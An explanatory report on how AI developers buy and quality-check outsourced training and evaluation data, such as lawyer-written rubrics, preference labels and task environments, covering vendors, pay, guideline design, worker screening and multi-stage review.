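# Quality control of outsourced data for training and testing language models

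## What AI developers buy from data vendors, and who produces it

AI developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general command of language. In post-training, developers show the model good answers, score the answers it gives and have it practise tasks until it behaves as a useful assistant. They then test what it can do. Post-training and testing both require material that is not on the open web, such as an experienced lawyer's reasons for striking out a clause, and developers buy much of it from outside companies.

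The buyer is the AI developer or research group that orders the data. The vendor is the company that recruits and manages contractors and delivers their work. An item is one unit of data, such as a question with its answer or a pair of responses with a rating. Vendors usually deliver items in batches, and the buyer accepts or rejects each batch as a whole.

### What the products look like

One request can illustrate most of what vendors sell. A shopkeeper uploads a commercial lease and asks a chatbot who must pay for a leaking roof. Under clause 14, the landlord must pay for roof repairs up to $20,000 if the tenant gives written notice within 30 days.

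To produce a model answer, a property lawyer writes the reply the chatbot should have given. The developer trains the model to imitate thousands of such replies (supervised fine-tuning) and can also keep some as reference answers for tests.

A preference comparison takes less effort. The model writes two replies, and an annotator, a contractor who judges existing material, marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so a reply that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also use comparisons in evaluation, to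 measure how often a new model's replies are preferred to an old one's.

A rubric is a list of separate criteria for grading an answer. For the lease, it might give 5 points for finding that clause 14 makes the landlord responsible for the repair, 3 for the $20,000 limit and 2 for the 30-day notice. A reply that misses the limit scores 7 out of 10. Another language model usually does the grading, and developers can use the score as a reward in training or as a test result. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam.

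Test questions have an answer that a grader can check immediately. An example is "If the repair costs $26,000 and the tenant gave notice in time, how much does the tenant pay?", where the answer is $6,000. A benchmark is a collection of such questions with a scoring rule. Its owner often keeps some of the questions private as a held-out set, because a model trained on the answers would score well without being able to do the work.

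The most elaborate product is the task environment, a simulated workplace in which the model acts instead of only replying. It comes with a verifier, which is a program, test suite or grading model that decides whether the model completed the task. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade, describes an easy task in which the model enters a few invoices into an expenses system and the verifier compares amounts and dates. In a harder one, a boss writes only that they want to see someone in Shanghai next week and would like it arranged. The model has to work out from old messages whom the boss means, check the calendar for clashes and book the trip. The vendor must therefore build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does, return to their starting state after each attempt and keep parallel attempts separate. According to Huxiu, many vendors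 still deliver static material in which a person has recorded one correct path, which is little help when the model tries another.

The result is also hard to check. A "sent" notice in the mailbox doesn't show that the message went to the right person or included its attachment, and whether a trip suits the boss is a matter of judgment. Verifiers for such tasks therefore rely on rubrics, some with 40 or 50 criteria and a few with more than a hundred.

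### One item from order to delivery

Suppose a buyer finds its model weak on commercial leases and orders 2,000 prompts, each with a rubric. The buyer's researchers know which model the data is for and where that model fails. They share some of this with the vendor's project manager, who runs the job and answers to the buyer. The project manager receives a description of the task, a few sample items, a deadline and a price, then recruits the workers and writes the guidelines, which are the written instructions that define the task and what counts as correct.

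A content creator (a contractor who writes new material), in this case a property lawyer, then drafts the prompt and the rubric. The lawyer sees the guidelines, a form to fill in and often a chat window for trying the prompt on a model, because some buyers want only prompts that their model gets wrong. Vendors often withhold the buyer's name, run the project under a codename and refer only to "the client", and Advisor Perspectives reports hefty non-disclosure agreements. The lawyer may never learn what happened to the item, or whether it will be used to train the model or test it, though the two uses require somewhat different care.

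The item then goes to a reviewer, who checks work one piece at a time and approves, corrects or returns each piece. How much annotators and reviewers can talk varies. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted, typed rubrics into a shared table and queued on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes internal instructions for OpenAI projects that forbid reviewers from telling annotators why they suspect them of using AI.

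For this order, annotators would test the rubric. Two of them grade the same model reply, and if their scores differ, some criterion is probably vague. On other projects, annotators judge material from real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. An annotator can therefore see a stranger's private information and still know little about how the ratings affect the model. The buyer's identity is often kept secret from annotators, but these contractors evidently knew whose chatbot they were rating.

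Quality-control staff check samples of the reviewed work against the project's standard, which also checks the reviewers. Normally, only they and the project manager can see the whole project, including who makes which mistakes, which guideline confuses everyone, and how many items were sent back twice. The buyer receives a file of finished items. The vendor keeps the drafts and the records of disputes and hours worked, unless the contract requires a provenance record, which is a history of who made, checked and changed each item, when, and under which guidelines.

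Work often stops after a batch while the buyer tries out the data, and it may resume with new requirements or not at all. Between February and April 2026, vendors hired and dismissed Fowler on seven projects across four platforms. These interruptions matter for quality because a team that has just learned the guidelines may be gone when the next batch starts.

### From labels to professional judgment

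Ten years ago, most of this work required more patience than training. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president of the vendor Mercor, told Huxiu that in the period of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Much of the labour was cheap and far from the buyer. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) opens with a college graduate in Nairobi who took a job as an annotator.

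RLHF then created a demand for people who could tell a good paragraph from a bad one. By 2024 chatbots wrote fluently but still made mistakes that a lay annotator would miss. Models improved faster at programming, because code can be tested by running it, so a model can be trained without a person checking each answer. Law, medicine and finance have no such automatic test. Rubrics and environments are an attempt to build one, which takes people who know the job. Mahapatra described doctoral graduates and mathematics olympiad medallists writing out solution steps and grading standards. In Mahapatra's account, even they are no longer enough. If the task is to connect a customer database to a company's other tools, the vendor has to find someone who does that for a living rather than just a good Python programmer.

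Buyers choose which subjects to buy data on largely by their economic importance. For GDPval, its test of professional work, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output, then chose 44 occupations. According to Huxiu, the shift to this approach came six months to a year later in China.

### Vendors, pay and prices at the end of 2026

The best-known American vendors are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake AI, micro1 and Invisible Technologies. Surge AI recruits through a site named DataAnnotation, and Scale AI, in which Meta holds a large stake, runs the platform Outlier. Mechanize and Prime Intellect entered the market through environments rather than labelling. China has a younger group that includes UniPat, Humanlaya and Copula Lab. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

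Most figures about these companies come from the companies themselves and should be read with care. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and wrote that its network included more than five million experts. Far fewer work on a given day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Those contractors are fewer than one in 160 of the experts in the network. A buyer choosing a vendor should ask how many people are working for it each day.

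*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document on Mercor that The Information obtained in July. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. Roughly two thirds of revenue went to contractors. This is roughly consistent with the daily payments of $4 million, which come to about $1.5 billion a year, against annualised revenue of $2 billion in June. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 56% by 2030, partly through a different mix of business. Contractors would then receive less than half of what buyers pay.

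Hourly pay varies widely. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Bloomberg found Mercor advertising contract roles at $20 to $185 an hour in late 2025, and Surge offering company founders and venture capitalists up to $1,000. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 or more for specialists.

Prices per item rarely become public. People in the Chinese data trade told Huxiu that one record of how a user went about a task costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a workplace task with every step recorded costs around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). An order of 10,000 records at the lower rates costs 10 to 30 million yuan. Vendors base a quote on what the expert normally earns and how long the item takes, then add the cost of rubrics, software and error-checking. They can spread the total over several buyers if the contract allows a shared sale,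 but they have to recover the full cost of a dataset designed for one buyer from that buyer.

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. Forbes put the spending of the six largest at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans an Asian office for 2027 with such clients in mind.

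### Three ways to organise the work

A managed vendor sells finished data. It recruits the workers, writes or completes the guidelines, runs the review and delivers the data in batches, usually charging per item or per project. The buyer has little to organise but also sees little of how the work was done. The Chinese company Zhineng Zhishi (智能知识) works this way, using one platform to find experts and another to set up, assign and review tasks and check quality. Invisible Technologies also sells managed work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who annotated for the company said that earnings depended on the number of tasks completed.

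A talent marketplace finds, vets, signs up and pays contractors, then bills the buyer for their time by the hour, with a markup. The buyer, or a project manager working closely with it, directs the work, so the buyer can change the guidelines in an afternoon and read the questions that contractors ask. The buyer is also responsible for catching bad work. Mercor began as a recruiting tool, and much of its business still resembles a marketplace, but it now also sells evaluations and has bought Deeptune, which makes simulated office software. A buyer can't tell from the company's name which arrangement it is getting, so the contract has to state who writes the guidelines, who employs the reviewers and who pays for rework.

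Some buyers produce data in-house, using their own staff or specialists they hire directly. People familiar with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told Huxiu that nine in ten of its researchers work on data, and at some developers, groups label data while waiting for computing time. OpenAI has reportedly worked with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025). Errors are easier to trace with an in-house team because no intermediary separates it from the researchers who will use the data. But no developer employs enough tax accountants, nurses and architects to cover every field. Large buyers therefore combine in-house teams with other arrangements, and commonly do the final quality check themselves.

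### Why the buyer cannot see quality directly

A preference label records only which of two replies the annotator chose, so it looks the same whether they compared the replies for twenty minutes or clicked at random. One contractor told Cox about clicking at random or deliberately picking the worse reply. A rubric shows more of its writer's thinking, but if a property lawyer writes one that overlooks a notice period, only another property lawyer can tell, and the buyer went to a vendor because it lacked that expertise. Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality customers cannot judge even after purchase, with car repairs as the usual example.

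Hiring a second expert to check every item would help, but few buyers will pay for it, because it can add about half to the price. Suppose the lawyer needs three hours per item and the reviewer 45 minutes, both at $100 an hour. Contractors then receive $375 per item. If that is two thirds of the price, the buyer pays about $560 per item, or $1.1 million for all 2,000. An independent lawyer who spends two hours redoing each item would add $300 per item at the same ratio, or $600,000 in total.

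The model's performance also doesn't reliably show whether the data is good. A buyer can run an ablation, training one version of the model with the new data and one without it, then comparing the two. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to do this and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be badly flawed. But the buyer has often paid by then, and the comparison shows only the data's average effect. If 8% of the rubrics are wrong, the model may still improve, and the result doesn't identify the 160 bad items. Buyers also reword items to turn 100,000 into 300,000, which multiplies the errors too. Buyers of test questions don't get even this evidence, because a wrong answer key just lowers the scores of models that answered correctly.

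The vendor knows more about the work than the buyer does, but its interests differ. At a fixed price per item, it earns more when contractors work faster and loses money on every item it sends back for repair. So the buyer has to arrange for evidence of quality while the work is going on: second answers from people who have not seen the first, items with known answers mixed in, samples drawn before payment, and a record of who did what.

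## Writing the instructions and choosing the workers

The buyer and the vendor have to agree on what makes an item correct before anyone can judge one wrong. They write this down in the guidelines and then look for people who can apply them. A fault in the guidelines does more harm than a careless worker, because everyone who follows the guidelines repeats it.

### Deciding what counts as correct

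For the lease order, the buyer wants its model to give a shopkeeper advice that a competent property lawyer would endorse. An annotator can't mark that directly, so the project manager must break it into smaller judgments. Suppose a first draft of the guidelines reads, "Give 5 points if the reply correctly identifies who pays for the repair." The repair costs $26,000, and the model replies that the landlord pays as long as the tenant gives written notice within 30 days. One annotator awards the points because clause 14 makes the landlord responsible for roof repairs. Another withholds them because the tenant will have to pay $6,000. Both interpretations of the instruction are reasonable, so telling the annotators to be more careful won't resolve the disagreement.

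The fix is to score responsibility and the amount separately: "Give 5 points if the reply makes the landlord responsible, even if it omits the limit. Give 3 points for the $20,000 limit under the next criterion." The project manager then adds the disputed reply to the guidelines as a worked example. The reply scores 7 out of 10, with 5 points for making the landlord responsible and 2 for the notice period.

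Sometimes the question itself has to be replaced. While building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked its labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labellers had to guess how the output would be used, because toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but help a customer who was training a filter to detect it. OpenAI dropped the question and asked instead whether the output denigrated a protected class, contained sexual or violent content, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Labellers can spot sexual content without guessing what the text is for, though judging what is "inappropriate" still depends a lot on taste.

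People also interpret ordinary words differently. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu, 2019), a review of research on medical exams, cites a survey of 70 UK examiners in which 51 took "always" to mean 100% of the time and three took it to mean 80%. Screen layout affects labels too. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which annotators marked between 27% and 34% of texts as hate speech, depending on which of five designs of the labelling task they used. It recommends putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and never asking two things in one question.

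*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on the experience of more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg. It recommends making one person responsible for the guidelines to keep them consistent. The guidelines should illustrate each label with ordinary cases, edge cases and similar-looking cases that the label doesn't cover. They should also state whether more than one answer can be valid and whether annotators may discuss items, which is not allowed if the project will compare their answers.

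Content creators need to know what makes an item worth including. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, ByteDance's Seed team trained its experts to tell exam questions from real work tasks. For example, "What notice must the tenant give under clause 14?" is an exam question. In a real task, the tenant, a shopkeeper, attaches the lease, two emails to the landlord and a builder's quote, and asks whether to pay the builder.

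### Testing the guidelines before the work starts

In a pilot, several annotators label the same few items independently. Where they disagree, the project manager asks each annotator how they read the rule, as Tseng and colleagues advise. The answers are more useful than the agreement figure because they show which sentence to rewrite. After the revision, the same people label another set. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) gives two as the usual number of rounds. It recommends a kappa of at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which is ambitious for tasks that involve taste.

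Pilots are usually small. *EvidenceOutcomes*, a 2025 dataset of outcomes from clinical trials, used pilot batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts before its guidelines became "version 1". Starting with ten makes sense because the worst faults in the guidelines show up almost at once.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 samples, after which five annotators labelled each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, which the paper presents as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people picking at random from five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time. A buyer learns more by asking how often the annotators split three to two.

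Buyers can now find many weak rules in their draft guidelines before paying any annotators. They have several language models label the same items using the draft, then read the items on which the models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses this method to decide where experts should spend their time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some reason to expect it to work, since agreement between subject-matter experts in that study fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the models disagreed. But the drop also suggests that some texts are so hard that experts will disagree on them however the guidelines are written. For those texts, buyers can use the guidelines to impose a convention or to have annotators set them aside.

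If agreement stays low, the project manager can retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) favors rewriting, which is surely right for outsourced work, because annotators hired later get the written guidelines but not the training.

### How workers qualify

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT shows how buyers chose workers in the early days of RLHF. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its researchers. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise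 sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers and a writing score of 6, but used its judgment to make the final choice.

The company also hired a comparison group from the same vendors without testing them. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers, so the screening evidently didn't select more consistent workers. It may have selected workers who were better at recognising sensitive text, which was its purpose, but agreement rates don't measure that.

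None of these tests required knowledge of a profession, and none of the 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey had a doctorate. The tests have changed as the work has moved towards whole tasks with rubrics.

Mercor's procedure for APEX, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting, law and medicine, is typical of newer procedures. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates first had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who knew their field and could explain their reasoning went on to a paid assessment of one to two hours, in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave contracts to those who passed, with priority for people who had labelled data before. During the project it checked in with the experts, gave them feedback and dismissed those who performed poorly. The pool grew from 76 to 137 experts under the same procedure, while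 the private test set grew from 200 cases to 400.

ByteDance first gave candidates an exam in their field, then a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator reviewed the trial. According to *Xpertbench*, the reviewer could reject a weak trial or return it for revision. Returning it is a good idea because the buyer learns whether the candidate can take correction.

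A trial task deserves more weight than an interview because it is a sample of the job, and it costs little. For *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video editing tasks, the organisers screened about 50 candidates and accepted 20. If 50 lawyers each did a 90-minute trial at $100 an hour and the buyer kept 20, the trials would cost $7,500, or $375 per lawyer kept, which is what a contractor earns for one item on the lease order. The buyer would also have to pay someone to read the trials, but without them it may pay for reading bad work later.

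Interviews by AI are cheaper still. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026) describes the company's standard interview, a 20-minute video call in which a voice agent goes through the candidate's CV and asks follow-up questions. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts for other compatible roles. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, more than a human team could practically have interviewed. But retakes let more unsuitable candidates through. If such a candidate has a 20% chance of passing each time, independently, one attempt and three retakes give a 59% chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁴). The interview also favours good talkers, who may write poor rubrics. Mercor checks identity separately, since someone else could sit the interview.

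Short labelling tests let many weaker candidates pass by luck. If the pass mark is 85%, a candidate who is right 80% of the time will pass a 20-item test 41% of the time, but a 50-item test only 19% of the time. A candidate who is right 90% of the time fails about one time in eight at either length, so a vendor short of specialists should allow a second attempt with new items. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required candidates to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam and reach a kappa above 0.75 on 50 trial items.

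### Training people and letting them go

People who pass the test still apply the guidelines differently. In a calibration session, everyone labels the same batch and an expert goes through the results with them. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated premise, annotators attended a two-hour introduction and then labelled a training batch alone. The lead expert gave feedback mainly on systematic errors. This is a sensible use of an expert's time, because a misunderstanding, unlike a slip, affects every similar item.

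The data company Centific worked this way on a larger scale. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which annotators marked personal data, such as passport numbers, in texts from 13 combinations of language and country. Candidates needed 85% on a qualification test. For each combination, Centific ran a pilot of up to 170 tasks, a training phase of up to 1,200, and then production. Every week, staff sorted the disagreements by cause. For example, annotators confused the security code on a bank card with a PIN, and social security numbers with health numbers. Staff then focused retraining on the most common errors, using right and wrong examples.

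Recall, here roughly the share of texts in which an annotator found and correctly named all the personal data, rose from 2% to 97% for Portuguese in Portugal and from 80% to 96% for Arabic. It fell slightly for Dutch in the Netherlands and for Chinese in both China and Singapore. The rise from 2% is too large to credit to retraining alone. The Portuguese pilot had only 25 to 30 tasks, so one misunderstood instruction could have caused errors in nearly all of them. Centific also revised the guidelines between phases, and there was no comparison group without retraining. The better reason to track error patterns is that trainers can use them to decide what to teach.

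The vendor has to remove people who don't improve, but a vendor that can drop anyone it likes can also drop people whose answers are inconvenient. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) guarded against this by having a separate team manage the annotators. That team could exclude someone only for reasons unrelated to the measures under study, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with colleagues. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. A buyer can ask any vendor for the same calculation. Low agreement alone is a risky reason to remove someone, because the person who disagrees may be the only lawyer who spotted the notice period, so someone should read the work before dismissing its author.

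### Experts or generalists

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 students and crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Everyone read a 250-word explanation and practised on ten examples. The better half averaged 78.5% accuracy, but the majority vote was right on 86.2% of the items. When a task can be explained this briefly, a buyer may do better to pool several generalists' answers than to rely on one above-average annotator.

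The best language model scored 94.5%, ahead of all but one of the human annotators. A buyer may not need people for most of the work when labels are this well defined. Hartmann still found human reasoning useful on contested items, because it exposed inconsistencies in the categories.

Experts and non-experts can differ widely when judging quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Fabbri and colleagues in which experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries had a correlation close to zero. At first, the crowdworkers agreed among themselves more than the experts did, with 0.49 against 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, but the experts reached 0.71 in a second round. A buyer who looked only at first-round agreement would have hired the crowdworkers, who tended to give a summary similar scores on every quality. *When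 Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) warns against treating even expert ratings as ground truth, because three experts who rated the same conversations had reasonable disagreements.

Generalists are therefore a reasonable choice when the guidelines can determine the answer, and experts are worth their price when the answer depends on knowledge that no guidelines can supply. Many jobs include both kinds of work, and Tseng and colleagues suggest splitting those jobs up. On the lease order, a generalist can check that every amount in the rubric appears in the lease, but only a lawyer can tell whether a court would enforce the clause.

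A credential shows even less about whether someone can write a good test question. Medical schools have known this for decades, since doctors write their exams. One study in the review by Karthikeyan and colleagues found flaws in a third of the questions on a basic science test, although the school had guidelines for writing them. Another study compared 555 questions from three schools and found that writers trained by the US National Board of Medical Examiners wrote better questions than their untrained colleagues. The raters had the same training, so they may have favoured its style. At King Saud University, questions improved each year as training workshops continued.

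One training session is probably too little to teach someone to write good multiple-choice questions. *Efficacy of Faculty Development Training Workshops (FDTWs) on Writing High-Quality Multiple-Choice Questions* concludes that a one-day workshop cannot teach the skill, though it relies heavily on participants' opinions. *Xpertbench* lists 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences among its contributors. A buyer can infer from these that the contributors know their subjects, but a trial task is better evidence that they can write a question with one defensible answer.

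### A small team or a large pool

Suppose it takes six paid hours, or $600, to qualify and calibrate one lawyer. Preparing 20 lawyers then costs $12,000, or $6 for each of the 2,000 lease items, and each lawyer writes 100 items. Preparing 200 lawyers costs $120,000, or $60 per item, and each writes ten, which is barely enough to get past beginners' mistakes. But in the smaller team, one lawyer's misreading spoils 100 items, and prompts from 20 people soon start to resemble one another.

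ByteDance accepted the higher cost to get variety. It allowed each expert at most three prompts, so its 1,346 tasks needed at least 449 people. That makes sense for a benchmark, where each item matters a lot. For thousands of training rubrics, a stable team of a few dozen is usually better value, provided the buyer gives it steady work. A vendor that dismisses the team after each batch has to pay to prepare workers again.

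Another risk with preference data is that the model will learn the tastes of a small group. OpenAI tested this by dividing its labellers into five groups and training reward models on four of them at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test shows little about how well the model would suit people OpenAI would not have hired.

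### When the rules change halfway

Even after a good pilot, production turns up cases that nobody foresaw, and the guidelines may have to change. Tseng and colleagues divide such changes into updates and modifications. An update clarifies the guidelines without contradicting them, so finished items remain valid. A modification changes what counts as correct, so someone has to check, redo or discard earlier work. On the lease order, adding a worked example is an update. Requiring replies to mention the $20,000 limit to earn the 5 points is a modification, and the buyer should approve it, because the buyer will probably pay for the rework. In either case, the project manager gives the document a new version number and an effective date and tells everyone in writing at the same time. Each item's provenance record should include the version of the guidelines used to make it.

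The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) warns that a late change to the guidelines means correcting all the earlier data. *EvidenceOutcomes* made three main changes after version 1 of its guidelines, including one about when to include the words "from baseline" in an outcome. Its annotators then revised their annotations of 500 abstracts.

When guidelines change, projects can narrow the search for affected items if they have recorded why each item got its label. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) have annotators choose the guideline clauses that apply to a text, and a fixed table converts the clauses into a label. When a clause changes, the project manager looks up the items for which annotators chose it. In a trial with four annotators, this took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, against 60 for ordinary labelling. In 66 of the 115 cases where two annotators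 chose different clauses, the label was the same, so ordinary labelling would have counted these cases as agreement. If one of those clauses changes, the two annotators' labels may differ.

Suppose the vendor has finished 1,200 lease items when the rule on cost limits changes, and a lawyer takes half an hour to recheck each one, at a cost of $50. Rechecking everything costs $60,000. If 180 items cite the rule, rechecking only those costs $9,000.

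This lookup works when a rule gets narrower, but it can miss items when a rule gets wider. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical literature on prion diseases, annotators at first left "died" and "death" unlabelled, but later guidelines counted both as complications. The old annotations contain no label to look up, so somebody has to search the texts for the words. When there is no term to search for, checking a random sample helps. If a lawyer checks 60 of the other 1,020 lease items at random, at a cost of $3,000, and none needs changing, the buyer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,020, or roughly 50 items, need changing.

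Labels can be unsuitable for a new purpose even if every annotator followed the rules. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A careful labeller could therefore prefer opposite replies to the same prompt, depending on which instructions applied. Both judgments would appear in the data file as a choice between A and B, and only the version number of the instructions would distinguish them.

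## Organising creation, review and correction

Even a good lawyer with clear guidelines will sometimes misread a clause, usually without noticing, so someone else has to check each item before the buyer receives it. The project manager decides how many people check each item, whether they see the lawyer's answer first, and what they may do when they find a mistake.

### From first draft to release

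When a lawyer submits a lease item, a script first runs the checks that need no judgment. The attached lease must open, every field must contain text, the rubric's points must add up to 10, and the prompt must not repeat an earlier one. A reviewer then reads the item and either approves it or returns it with comments. The lawyer corrects it and resubmits it, preferably to the same reviewer, who already knows what was wrong. On a careful project, a second reviewer checks the approved version. Quality-control staff draw a sample from the items that pass, and the buyer decides whether to accept the batch.

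Vendors' software follows much the same order. Mercor's *RL Studio (RLS)*, a guide for the company's contractors, lists statuses from Pending through In Review to Approved, with Needs Edits for tasks a reviewer has sent back and others for quality-control checks. New contractors normally work on one task at a time until a reviewer has approved their first. This is a good rule because a contractor who has misunderstood the guidelines spoils one item instead of ten, but it requires a reviewer who can respond the same day.

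Scale AI's *Add Review Levels*, an older help page, recommends one level of review for most projects and quality-control audits of 10 to 20% of tasks. For the lease order, a 10% sample is 200 items. At 45 minutes each, checking them takes 150 hours and costs $15,000. The sample should include some work from every reviewer, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything may go unnoticed.

*The Review stage*, a help page from the annotation software maker V7, advises that senior members of the outside workforce review outsourced work before the buyer's own experts do. That order keeps the buyer's experts from spending time on errors the vendor could have caught. According to Scale AI's *Quality Tab*, a buyer on the company's platform can approve a task, fix a minor error or reject the task with comments. A buyer should count the errors it fixes, because otherwise the vendor's work will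 look better than it was.

Task environments need an extra stage of building and testing, since a task can pass review as a written description and still not run. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with more than 250 experts. The experts submit projects from their own past work, with the input files, the software, the expected output and a way to score it. Like conference referees, reviewers give verdicts from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers then build the task and test it. If they find a gap, the system emails the expert. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the scoring is neither too narrow nor too lenient, and that the task includes enough information to complete it. Sun and colleagues count 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still waiting for quality control. A buyer should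 therefore ask a vendor how many items have passed the last stage, as well as how many exist.

Queues tend to form at review. If 20 lawyers each take three hours to draft an item and a review takes 45 minutes, five reviewers can keep up. If the reviewers return 40% of the items and spend another 20 minutes checking each corrected version, the project needs six.

A return rate of 40% is realistic for complex work. In *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting tasks drawn largely from the files of the energy company Enron, about 40% of the 172 workflows were revised at least once, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of checking. The work took over 700 hours, or about four hours per workflow. One of the five annotators worked only as a reviewer and checked everything, while the other four created workflows and reviewed part-time. Having one person review everything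 keeps the standard consistent, but any misunderstanding that person had about accounting could affect the whole benchmark. Only two of the five had a background in finance, so a buyer would want to know whether the full-time reviewer was one of them.

A high revision rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts were poor or the reviewers strict. A rate close to zero is more worrying, because few people write complex tasks correctly the first time. Buyers can ask vendors for each reviewer's rate.

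### Who may change an item

Creators should not approve their own items. A lawyer who writes the criterion "gives notice within 30 days" knows when the 30 days begin and may not notice that the start date is missing. A creator paid a fixed price per item also has a financial reason to approve quickly. Scale AI's *Auditing Evaluations* describes software that requires the person who does a task, the first auditor and the second auditor to be three different people. Two colleagues could still approve each other's work as a favour, so assigning reviews at random is safer than letting reviewers choose.

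Vendors differ on whether reviewers may correct work themselves. Scale AI's auditors can return a task, fix it or approve it. iMerit's *Reviewing*, a guide to an annotation platform, describes read-only stages, where reviewers can only accept or reject a task, and others where they may edit it first. Encord's *Tasker Review* notes that whether reviewers can edit depends on the customer's process.

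It is faster for a reviewer to fix a mistake than to send the item back through the queue. But a creator who isn't told about the correction may repeat the mistake in many later items, and nobody has checked the reviewer's version. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers fix spelling and formatting but require them to return the item if a correction could change a grade. If a reviewer rewrites a criterion anyway, someone else should approve it, because the reviewer is now one of its authors.

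Returning an item for correction helps only if the reviewer's comments are useful. Mercor's *Quality Control Academy Fellowship* advertises a three-hour course that pays prospective auditors $50 to $150 and teaches them to explain what is wrong, why it matters and how to fix it. The comment "Rubric unclear" doesn't tell the lawyer what to change. A better comment is "The notice criterion doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, so two graders could disagree. Add the starting date from clause 14." The course also teaches auditors to put the project's instructions ahead of their own taste when judging work. An auditor who thinks the instructions are wrong should tell the project manager instead of failing every item that follows them.

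Approval should also lock the item. Otherwise, a creator can change the answer later, and the record will still show that a reviewer approved it. Mercor's guide warns contractors that the system may restrict edits after approval. A reopened item should go back through review.

### What a second review adds

Suppose 400 of the 2,000 first drafts on the lease order (20%) contain a fault, and each reviewer catches 70% of the faulty drafts they see. The first reviewer misses 120, or 6% of the order. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second catches 84 of those 120, leaving 36 faulty drafts, or 1.8% of the order. If both reviewers miss the same faults, all 120 remain and the rate stays at 6%.

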